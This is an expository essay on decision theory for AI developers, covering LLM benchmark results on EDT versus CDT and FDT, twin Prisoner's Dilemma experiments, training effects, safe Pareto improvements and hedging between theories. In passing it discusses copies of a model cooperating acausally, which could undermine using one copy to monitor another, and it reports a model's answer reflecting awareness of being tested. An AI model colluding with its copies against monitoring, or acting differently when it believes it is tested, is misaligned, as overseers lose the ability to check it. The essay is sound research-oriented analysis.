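The 2024 study found that models with higher capability scores tended to give more EDT answers to the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes the same pattern among the company's recent models. Capability and agreement with EDT also rose when a model used more computation to answer. Anthropic measures agreement with EDT partly because models that favour EDT may cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it risky to use one copy to monitor another.

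However, "agreement with EDT" may be the wrong description. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT and a different one from EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory is correct.

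The difference matters a great deal in the running example, where an EDT agent gives in to a counterpart it knows to be fixed and an FDT agent may not. DTBench barely distinguishes the two because EDT and FDT almost always agree on its questions, as members of the team behind the dataset explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model. Cooper went through 17 questions on which that model didn't fully agree with EDT and found only two where updatelessness could be the reason. The team tentatively plans to measure updatelessness separately. Until then, a developer whose successor gets a higher EDT score learns something about its acausal reasoning but very little about whether it will turn down a fixed counterpart.

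Some attitude questions also measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a user after noticing that her program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times it was asked, which counts as the CDT answer. But a firm believer in EDT might also say no, because she didn't think assistants had a duty to raise such things.

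A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by watching what models do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% upward. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and the older GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that.

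The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the total for both players. If it accurately reflects how they decided, the six that cooperated did so because of acausal reasoning rather than kindness to their partners.

GPT-5.4 mini acted as CDT recommends and the six cooperators acted as EDT recommends, so none of them made an obvious mistake. Haiku's behaviour is much harder to defend because it stopped cooperating as its partner became more like it. Neither theory explains this, since greater similarity should make cooperation more attractive to an EDT agent and make no difference to a CDT agent.

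The point at which a model switches to cooperation is less revealing than it looks, because it depends on what the model expects from a partner who *doesn't* choose as it does. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Let s be the probability that the partner's choice is tied to the agent's own. If the partner otherwise defects, an EDT agent calculates:

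Cooperate: s × 1 − (1 − s) × 1 = 2s − 1

Defect: 0

The agent cooperates when s is above 0.5. If the partner otherwise does the opposite of what the agent does, cooperating is still worth 2s − 1, but defecting is now worth 2(1 − s), so the agent cooperates only when s is above 0.75. Kundu and colleagues found models making each of these assumptions, although the first was more common. Two models can therefore follow the same theory but start cooperating at different values of s because they make different factual assumptions about the partner.

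Other results look like plain errors. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. No decision theory recommends responding to a score known to be noise, because the score isn't evidence of anything and doesn't cause anything.

### Whether agreement among capable models is evidence

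If better reasoners increasingly favour FDT or EDT, one might infer that those theories are probably better. People often trust experts whose work they can't check. A model that rarely makes mistakes about what the theories imply also seems well placed to compare them. Anthropic's finding about computation strengthens the case. A model that thinks for longer has had the same training as one that answers quickly, so something about the extra thinking must be changing its answers.

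But extra thinking also gives a model more time to recall what it has read. In one attitude question, a version of the termite letter, the agent can pay $100 million, and the feared scandal would cost it $150 million. Mythos 5 correctly worked out that EDT would pay and that CDT and FDT would refuse. It then recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing, and concluded that this was the expected answer. Anthropic adds that the model's choice may partly reflect awareness that it was being tested.

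If the models have all read the same arguments, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model is 60% likely to favour a theory if the theory is correct and 40% likely if it isn't. One model's support then multiplies the odds that the theory is correct by 1.5. Ten models that reached the same opinion independently would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Ten models that all took their opinion from the same texts would still multiply them by only 1.5, and by less if those texts would have persuaded them whether or not the theory was correct.

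Training rewards can also change a model's attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more* describes an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers repeatedly gave it a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used in the calculation above. For each prompt, they collected 16 attempts, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the reasoning in those that scored above the group's average.

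Suppose eight of the attempts cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so it averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens the reasoning that led to defection, even though 16 cooperators would get 1 each and 16 defectors would get nothing.

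After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from EDT to CDT, and two moved the other way. Nobody had given it a new argument for CDT. A scoring rule that instead rewarded all 16 attempts for their combined payoff would have favoured cooperation.

The researchers chose a simple setting where the effect would be easy to see, and they think it very unlikely that developers train commercial models on anything so close to the twin dilemma. They don't know how large the effect is in ordinary training. Somebody who takes the models' agreement seriously could even use the result as support. Anthropic notes an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, tends to push models towards CDT. If so, the strongest models have moved away from CDT despite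 that pressure, and something else must explain the trend. The explanation might be insight, but it might also be the many online discussions in which FDT's supporters argue for it.

The evidence would be more convincing if developers trained several models without any writing on decision theory, under different reward schemes, and the more capable ones still converged. Even then, the models might have come to care about the same things rather than corrected a mistake. For now, the trend is mainly useful for forecasting. A developer should expect a more capable successor to cooperate more readily with its copies, whether or not she thinks that is the right choice.

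### How an evaluator's theory enters the score

Evaluators can unintentionally pass on a decision theory to an AI system. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that takes whichever action it expects its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. If the agent plays chess, it makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) uses such an agent as a simplified model of reinforcement learning and asks whose decision theory it will follow.

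His answer depends on what the overseer sees. He considers two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. In the first, the overseer bases the reward on how much money she sees the agent receive. The overseer's own decision theory then makes no difference, because she has nothing left to estimate. An EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

In the second version, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, so she has to estimate how much good the choice did. If she uses EDT's formula, she rewards the agent with 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a CDT agent will then take one box, because its choice *causes* the reward. If she uses CDT's formula, she gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes than for taking one, and even an EDT agent will take both.

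| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | both boxes | one box |
| EDT | CDT | one box | both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | one box | one box |

In the second version, once the agent has taken one box, a CDT overseer agrees that it probably got the million, so the most accurate estimate of the outcome is the one EDT's formula gives. But if she bases rewards on her honest estimates, she will teach the agent to take one box, which she considers irrational. To teach it to take both, she has to give rewards that she knows are poor estimates of what the agent received.

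The same thing can happen when an evaluator scores a bargainer's policy before any deals take place. If half the counterparts are readers who have already predicted that policy, EDT's formula gives a refuser the higher score and CDT's gives it to a conceder, as happened when the evidential and causal judges were choosing a successor. A system trained to maximise her scores will become a refuser if she uses EDT's formula and a conceder if she uses CDT's, whatever theory the system itself uses. If she then reports that the successor outscores its predecessor, the higher score may show only that the successor has learned her theory.

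Oesterheld's proof covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation. He leaves open what happens when the overseer relies partly on the action and partly on its results, as many evaluators will in practice. He suggests that a designer who wants the overseer to settle questions of decision theory should have the overseer give the reward before seeing any results, though this makes the reward less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the designer bases the reward on profits instead, those questions are left to the agent, and the designer may not know which theory it follows.

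## Reaching a verdict without settling the dispute

A developer whose scores depend on her own decision theory can look for judgements that would be the same if she held a different one. If she finds none, she can ask how to act while unsure which theory is correct. The proposals for doing this differ in how many cases they cover and how much they assume.

### Changes that every theory supports

Unanimity is the most cautious rule. The developer lists the theories she takes seriously and works out what a judge following each one would choose. She accepts a change only if at least one judge prefers it and none objects. When causal, evidential and updateless judges chose a successor at q = 0.5, all three built the refuser only if readers had not yet made their predictions. A change from conceder to refuser therefore passes under unanimity at that point. Later the rule yields no verdict, because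 first the causal judge and then the evidential judge objects.

Unanimity is a neutral standard when it gives an answer. A developer who accepts only CDT can agree with its verdicts, because no change passes without the causal judge's consent, and the same goes for a follower of EDT or UDT. The rule may cover more real cases than the thought experiments suggest, since a developer about to release a system that no counterpart has seen is often choosing before counterparts make their predictions. But counterparts may already have formed expectations about the new system by studying the old one, in which case the causal judge would again object.

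The rule extends slightly, to cases where one theory is indifferent and the other has a preference. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the first box is always empty and the second may hold $1,000,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time. A CDT agent is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, because the first box adds nothing. An EDT agent values taking only the second box at $990,000 and taking both at $10,000. MacAskill and colleagues think that even somebody with 90% confidence in CDT should take only the second box, since she loses nothing by CDT's standard. If the first box instead holds $980,000, the EDT agent is indifferent, because it values each choice at $990,000. CDT's preference for taking both boxes then decides the choice.

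The bargaining equivalent is a demand for all 10 units. Against a fixed counterpart, accepting and refusing both leave the agent with nothing, so causal and evidential decision theory rank them equally. Updateless decision theory ranks refusing higher, because counterparts who foresee a refusal will offer 5. The unanimity rule therefore favors refusing. But if the demand leaves the agent a hundredth of a unit, causal and evidential decision theory rank accepting higher, and the rule gives no verdict, just as it would if refusing lost the agent 2 units.

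The result also depends on who compiles the list. If the developer includes a theory on which an agent should never turn down an offer, no switch to a refuser can pass. She will have good reasons to leave that theory out, but the unanimity requirement can't be one of them. The judges must also share an estimate of q. A causal judge who thinks q is 0.3 will object to the refuser even before the predictions are made, for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

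Withholding a verdict also has consequences. Suppose that readers have already made their predictions and that two developers have the same beliefs, values and pair of candidate systems. If both accept only unanimous changes, each developer keeps a conceder if its predecessor conceded and a refuser if its predecessor refused.

### Making a clash less costly

Unanimity is easier to reach if a change leaves both sides' demands alone and only reduces the damage when those demands clash. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider players who have representatives play a game for them. By default, the players would tell their representatives to play as well as they can. The paper asks whether other instructions would be a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how the parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off than under the original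 bargain, however that would have gone.

In the running example, a refuser and a fixed counterpart both end up with nothing. Suppose they arrange in advance that a clash will pay each of them 1 unit, and neither changes its behaviour in any other way. At q = 0.5, the refuser's average is then:

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

That is half a unit more than before. The counterparts' average also rises by half a unit, and no deal gets worse for anyone. Given that the agent is a refuser, all three judges can approve of the arrangement, even once they know that the counterpart is fixed.

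DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define the idea for bargainers that are computer programs. Let p be the pair of programs that the parties would have used, and let f be a change that turns p into a new pair, f(p). The change is an SPI if, for each party and every possible p:

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p)

At least one party must also do strictly better for some p.

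In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get nothing. This can easily happen, because each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot, believing that the other will probably give way.

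DiGiovanni and colleagues give each assistant a "renegotiation program" built around its default program. The new program first checks whether its counterpart is also a renegotiation program. If so, it works out how the two default programs would have interacted. If they would have clashed, and both sides propose the same better outcome, it carries out that outcome. Otherwise it runs the default. If the defaults would have clashed and both assistants propose the third slot instead, their principals meet and get 1 each.

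The parties don't have to agree on what would be fair. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, regards this as a major advantage over bargaining solutions such as Nash's.

The group also describes a form of SPI that one side can start alone. An agent builds a successor with a "surrogate goal", such as a strong dislike of an outcome that doesn't harm the original agent. If the successor gives in to threats against this new goal exactly as often as it would have to ordinary threats, a blackmailer loses nothing by threatening the new goal instead. If she then carries out her threat, she doesn't harm what the original agent cared about.

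### What the parties would have done

The requirement that behaviour otherwise stay the same is hard to meet, because making a clash less harmful makes refusing more attractive. When a clash yields 1, the refuser averages 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. This beats the conceder's 2 whenever q is above 0.25, down from the earlier threshold of 0.4.

Suppose q is 0.3. Without the arrangement, the agent concedes, keeps 2 units and leaves its counterpart with 8. With the arrangement, an agent that is free to reconsider refuses and averages 2.2, a gain of 0.2. Readers now get 5 and fixed counterparts get 1, so the counterparts' average falls from 8 to 2.2. Counterparts may also change their behaviour, because a reader's advantage over a fixed counterpart falls from 5 units per refuser to 4. If studying an agent uses up half a unit per deal, it is now worthwhile only if more than one in eight agents is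 a refuser, instead of one in ten.

A sensible counterpart will therefore join only if joining doesn't bring tougher demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two baselines for judging whether demands are tougher. Under "participation independence", the agent demands what it would have demanded if this counterpart had stayed out of the arrangement. Under "foreknowledge independence", it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the counterpart would stay out.

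The agent at q = 0.3 became a refuser because it expected clashes to be less harmful, and it may now refuse everyone, including counterparts who haven't joined. If it does, it satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence, since an agent that expected to gain nothing from a clash would have conceded. The group hasn't settled which condition counterparts should insist on.

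Checking either condition means finding out how an agent would have behaved in circumstances that didn't arise. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can read the other's code exactly and so work out how the other would have responded to a different program. Without that assumption, one party may have to infer the answer from the other's past behaviour, and the two may draw different inferences. FDT's supporters also have yet to give a general answer to a similar question about what a decision procedure would have produced in another situation, so parties who disagree about decision theory can end up disagreeing about who kept their side of the arrangement.

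Even if an SPI leaves nobody worse off than the original bargain, each party still needs a reason to join. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player always expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, provided the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. That proviso matters because an agent that reasons acausally might believe that agents who join tend to face tougher demands, which would make joining bad news. The definition of an SPI doesn't account for this, since it compares f(p) with the same p, much as the argument for two-boxing compares acts while holding the prediction fixed. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the effect of an AI system's views on decision theory among its open questions about SPIs.

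A second, stronger result in the same paper guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient agreement, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Suppose the only efficient deals in the running example are 2 for the agent and 8 for the counterpart, or 5 each. The lowest payoffs are then 2 for the agent and 5 for the counterpart. If the players received these amounts in a clash, a refuser would lose nothing by turning down a fixed counterpart, and neither the causal nor the evidential judge would still have a reason to object.

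A reader would then get 5 by demanding 8 and clashing, the same as she gets by offering an even split, so the refusal would no longer deter her. If the clash gave her slightly less than 5, she would again prefer to offer the even split. Relatedly, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that the program behind this result needs reworking because offering the fallback unconditionally invites exploitation.

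Other work on SPIs makes different assumptions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that a counterpart can check just by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain options. Such promises could help a developer whose counterparts can't read her system's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that proofs about SPIs typically assume that players won't use strictly dominated options, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, compare games using assumptions about how their outcomes correspond, without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

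An EDT agent chooses a dominated option when it cooperates in the twin dilemma, so a proof that assumes bargainers never choose dominated options may not apply to those that reason acausally.

An SPI also compares a bargainer only with the same bargainer plus an arrangement for handling clashes. It can show that a refuser with less damaging clashes is better than the original refuser, but not whether either is better than a conceder. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether AI models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs later. A developer could run the same kind of test on a successor. If the successor has committed to refusing in a way that prevents it from ever accepting a less damaging clash, it has given up something that followers of all these theories could want.

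### Weighting theories by credence

If the theories disagree and no side arrangement removes the conflict, a developer can try to weigh them. MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone unsure which decision theory is correct should consider how much is at stake under each. In their main example, Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only Box B, and is empty otherwise.

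By CDT's standard, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking Box B alone. By EDT's standard, Box B alone is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and both boxes are worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8 in favour of Box B. One way to weigh the theories is to multiply what is at stake on each by the agent's credence in it. If e is the credence in EDT and the rest goes to CDT, taking only Box B is better when:

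8.8 × e > 1 × (1 − e)

This holds for any e above about 0.10, so a person could be nearly 90% confident in CDT and still have reason to take one box.

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging between decision theories with a story about a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. The agent can buy the book for $5 and read it before deciding whether to take one box or both. Refusing to spend $5 when lives are at stake seems reckless. Yet EDT ranks buying the book and then taking one box below just taking one box, and CDT ranks buying it and then taking both below just taking both. Since neither theory can explain why the agent should buy the book, MacAskill and colleagues conclude that there is a sense of "ought" that takes uncertainty about decision theories into account. They also report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were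 higher for EDT.

The wager concerns altruists. If many other people reason similarly and face similar choices, an EDT agent's choice is evidence about what happens to everyone those people could save, whereas a CDT agent can ignore this because its choice doesn't affect them. Someone with 1% credence in EDT would need EDT's stakes to be 11.25 times as high before hedging favoured taking one box. If taking one box raised the probability that each of the others would do so by one percentage point, 1,025 such people would be enough to reach that threshold. MacAskill and colleagues consider this conservative, given how many people may live in the future. They think the same reasoning supports FDT against CDT.

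In an infinite universe, the stakes for EDT grow without limit as the agent considers larger regions. On one disputed method of comparing infinite worlds, any credence in EDT above zero is then enough to make the weighted verdict match EDT's. In that case, a developer who used weighting to give each theory some influence may as well have adopted EDT from the start.

The numbers in the running example are smaller. Suppose the readers have already made their predictions, and the causal judge thinks they are equally likely to have predicted a refuser or a conceder. The conceder is then ahead by 1.5 units by CDT's standard, while the refuser is ahead by 0.5 by EDT's. The developer should build the refuser if 0.5e > 1.5(1 − e), that is, if e is above 0.75.

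A 10% credence in EDT is enough to change this if there are more than 26 other developers who are certain to decide as she does, and she values their earnings as highly as her own. But a real altruist would also care about the counterparts. At q = 0.5, the joint total is 10 for conceders and 5 for refusers, so by EDT's standard she should build the conceder too, and the other developers strengthen the case. Causal, evidential and updateless judges who all want the largest joint total would agree on the conceder at every stage of the bargain. The wager therefore pushes an altruist towards EDT but not, in this case, towards tougher bargaining.

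All of this requires a common scale. Moral uncertainty raises a similar difficulty, since nobody knows how many deaths on a theory that judges acts by their consequences equal one broken rule on a theory that judges them by duties. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT use different probabilities, but both take the agent's values as given, so both calculations can use the same values.

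Critics may object that this choice of scale favours EDT. MacAskill and colleagues compare it to a dispute between total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of welfare, and average utilitarians, who want the highest average. If we assume the two theories have equal stakes in a world of one person, giving everyone an extra unit in a world of a million people matters a million times more on the total view than on the average view, so total utilitarianism would nearly always outweigh average utilitarianism.

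They reply with a case in which CDT has the higher stakes. Box A holds $10,000 for charity, and Box B may hold $20,000. The agent has an evil twin who will make the same choice with amounts half as large and give the money to a cause that cancels out the charity's work. By CDT's standard, two-boxing is still better by $10,000. By EDT's standard, one-boxing is better by only $4,800, because the twin's choice cancels half of what would have been a $9,600 advantage. So their scale doesn't guarantee that EDT wins. They admit such cases should be rare.

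The assumption of shared values looks less safe when UDT is one of the theories. Suppose the agent knows that its counterpart is fixed, and q was 0.5 at the start. According to CDT and EDT, refusing loses 2 units. According to UDT, refusing is the better policy by half a unit per deal, averaged over all the deals the agent might have faced. Since only half of those deals involve a fixed counterpart, this is equivalent to a gain of one unit per fixed counterpart the agent expects to meet. An updateless agent refuses on either figure, but the developer needs a credence in UDT above 0.8 to favour refusing if she uses the first, and above two thirds if she uses the second. Both calculations value outcomes in the same way, so she can't choose between them by appealing to shared values. And if UDT and its rivals differ partly in how much agents care about deals that never happened, the assumption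 of shared values is false.

The method also leads to a regress, because the rule for weighing decision theories is itself a theory about how to decide, and somebody could reasonably doubt it. One rival rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely and ignore the rest. To weigh these two rules, the developer needs a third, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has some solution. Given weights and a scale, the method can rank any two successors, which makes it far more useful than unanimity. But a developer who is certain of CDT has no reason to accept a result that depends on somebody else's credence in EDT.

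### Principles that don't depend on performance

Clifton and DiGiovanni concluded that no standard of good performance is enough without principles that people accept on other grounds. In decision theory, such a principle would be a claim about what makes a choice reasonable that does not depend on first counting winnings. Three such principles have had some influence, and they favour different theories.

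Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, starts with the worry that scholars fiercely dispute even the seemingly obvious basics of the field. The principle in his title is that impossible outcomes should not affect a choice. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, nobody takes one box and finds it empty, or takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. Without those outcomes, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The usual argument for taking both boxes relies on the excluded outcomes, because it compares what the agent gets with what the other choice would have yielded from the same boxes.

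This favours EDT over CDT, but a CDT agent can dispute the word "impossible". If the million is in the box, taking both boxes would cause her to get $1,001,000, even if she is certain she won't. The principle also applies only to perfect predictors, since a predictor who is right 99% of the time makes these outcomes only unlikely.

According to a comment on *decision theory and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes*, what counts as impossible depends on what the agent knows. In the counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 prize is possible until the agent learns how the coin landed. If we apply the principle at the moment of choice, the agent shouldn't pay, and a bargainer who knows its counterpart is fixed should ignore the 5 units that a reader would have offered. Some defenders of updateless theories instead call an outcome impossible if it doesn't happen under the policy the agent actually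 follows. In that sense, if every counterpart were an accurate reader, a refuser's loss from refusing a demand for 8 would be impossible, because it would never receive such a demand.

Dynamic consistency requires that an agent carry out the plan it judged best at the start, unless something happens that the plan didn't allow for. The principle favours UDT only in this stronger version, which gives the earlier judgement authority over the later one. CDT and EDT bargainers can satisfy a weaker version by making only plans they expect to carry out, as the "sophisticated" bargainer did.

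The third principle, guaranteed payoffs, comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring, it should choose the act that gives it the most utility. The main example is a choice between two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the agent knows it contains a bomb. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right-hand box. No one will ever predict the agent's behaviour again.

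As *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* explains, CDT and EDT agents go right and lose $100. An FDT agent goes left and burns to death, because if its decision procedure had recommended going left, the predictor would have foreseen this and not placed the bomb. Most people will find the FDT agent's choice hard to accept. An FDT supporter can answer that CDT and EDT agents are the ones who fail to maximise utility, judged by what they could have expected before the prediction.

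Another reply uses a bet that resembles the counterfactual mugging. A predictor bets $2 against an agent's $1 on a fair coin toss, but if she loses, she pays only if she expects that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that would pay gains $0.50 on average, while one that follows the principle of guaranteed payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so it gains nothing.

| Principle | Theories it favours | Answer to a counterpart known to be fixed |
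|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance of impossible outcomes, applied at the moment of choice | EDT | accept |
| Dynamic consistency, in its stronger version | UDT | refuse if q was above 0.4 |
| Guaranteed payoffs | CDT and EDT | accept |

The guaranteed payoffs principle doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem with a closed box, so it can't separate CDT from EDT there. It also rarely applies to ordinary negotiations, where an agent may be 99% sure that its counterpart is fixed but is rarely certain.

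A developer who finds one of these principles compelling has a reason to prefer the theory it favours. But she should ask whether it appealed to her before she knew what it implied. If she accepts the principle of guaranteed payoffs only because the FDT agent's death seems absurd, she has restated her opinion about the bomb in more general terms. Someone who finds dynamic consistency more obvious will say she should give up her principle, and there is no further principle that both of them must accept.

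### Deferring to a wiser self

The stronger version of dynamic consistency creates a problem for agents that failed to think of a possibility at the start. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong post by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, notes that UDT in some senses doesn't learn, because a UDT agent never changes the probabilities it uses to judge its policies. The post proposes that an agent that discovers a new possibility should ask what prior it ought to have had if it had thought of that possibility at the start, then follow the policy that looks best under that prior.

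Suppose a predecessor has never imagined a fixed counterpart, so it assumes that everyone it meets is a reader. It commits to refusing demands for 8 and expects to get 5 every time. Then it receives a demand for 8. A "closed-minded" agent ignores the discovery that fixed counterparts exist and keeps refusing. An "open-minded" agent works out what share of counterparts it should have expected to be readers. It concedes if that share is 0.3 and keeps refusing if it is 0.7. An EDT agent would concede in both cases, because it considers only the counterpart in front of it.

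Macé and colleagues use the game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy, and she plans to go straight because she expects him to foresee this and swerve. She loses 1 unit if she swerves and 10 if they crash. He goes straight anyway, and for the first time she considers that he might be "crazy", meaning that he goes straight whatever her policy is. If she should have given this a probability above one tenth, swerving was the better policy from the start. She will therefore swerve if she gives the two types of driver equal probability.

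Other agents can exploit this openness. An agent who knows that the bargainer has never thought of fixed counterparts, and that it would settle on q = 0.3 if it did, can demand 8 to make it consider them. She gets 8, although she would have had to offer 5 to a closed-minded agent. Macé and colleagues show that a bargainer can't always avoid this exploitation while also following the policy that looks best from its revised prior. They think it should follow that policy, because an agent that accepts the revised prior can't consistently prefer a policy that does worse according to that prior.

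A developer could use this idea to judge a successor. She would work out what the predecessor should have committed to if it had considered the possibilities it overlooked. If the successor departs from the old commitments only in the ways this revision requires, it has improved by a standard that an updateless predecessor can recognise. The method can compare any two policies as long as someone can supply the revised prior. But it assumes that an agent should consult its earlier point of view, which CDT and EDT agents deny.

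Choosing the revised prior is also difficult. One popular rule is to leave the relative probabilities of the older hypotheses unchanged after a discovery. Critics reply that the discovery may be evidence for one of those hypotheses. Macé and colleagues mention that an agent may also discover better principles for setting priors, and leave open whether the agent should be equally open-minded about its values.

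DiGiovanni, who credits Clifton with the suggestion, takes the idea further by proposing that the agent accept any revision that a "maximally wise" version of itself would endorse. This protects the agent from its early mistakes, including philosophical ones. For example, an agent that worries about damaging conflicts might commit to accepting any offer above 20%, later learn of a policy that rejects unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable, and wish it had adopted that policy instead.

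Knowing more facts and making fewer errors would help make a version of the agent wiser, but they don't settle how an agent should respond to a counterpart it knows to be fixed. In 2025 DiGiovanni introduced the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that help define what would count as a catastrophic mistake, but where nobody can clearly verify which view is more correct. His examples include decision theory, how to form beliefs, what kind of thing an agent is, and how to act under uncertainty about such questions. So a developer who asks whether a wiser predecessor would have been updateless needs a view about what wisdom is, and people who favour different decision theories are likely to have different views.

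DiGiovanni illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary conversation between two copies of a highly capable AI system that shares its developers' values. They are considering whether to cooperate with distant agents they can't communicate with. One copy suggests asking more copies, but those would be in the same position. They then consider starting from the developers' recorded opinions and "idealising" them, until one asks what "idealising" means.

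Defining wisdom in advance can do lasting harm. DiGiovanni imagines an AI system that commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start. It defines that version as one with its current hypotheses, principles for setting priors and picture of what the world is made of. Later the system rejects Bayesian epistemology, the view that beliefs should be probabilities revised in the light of evidence, and stops thinking in terms of priors. Its commitment still requires it to act on the prior that a wise Bayesian would have chosen, so it has accidentally locked itself into a theory it now considers mistaken.

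People can't avoid the problem by handing it to a more capable successor. Competence tests can show that a system reasons accurately about questions with checkable answers, but DiGiovanni doubts that such accuracy guarantees sound attitudes to questions without checkable answers. The first system that people defer to will shape the views of the systems that follow, so people have to judge its attitudes before relying on its advice.

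A developer could leave "wise" undefined and let the system revise its meaning as it learns. That would avoid the accidental lock-in but weaken the system's commitments. If the other bargainer thinks the system might decide halfway through the deal that a wiser version of itself would have conceded, she has good reason to demand 8 and see whether it gives in.
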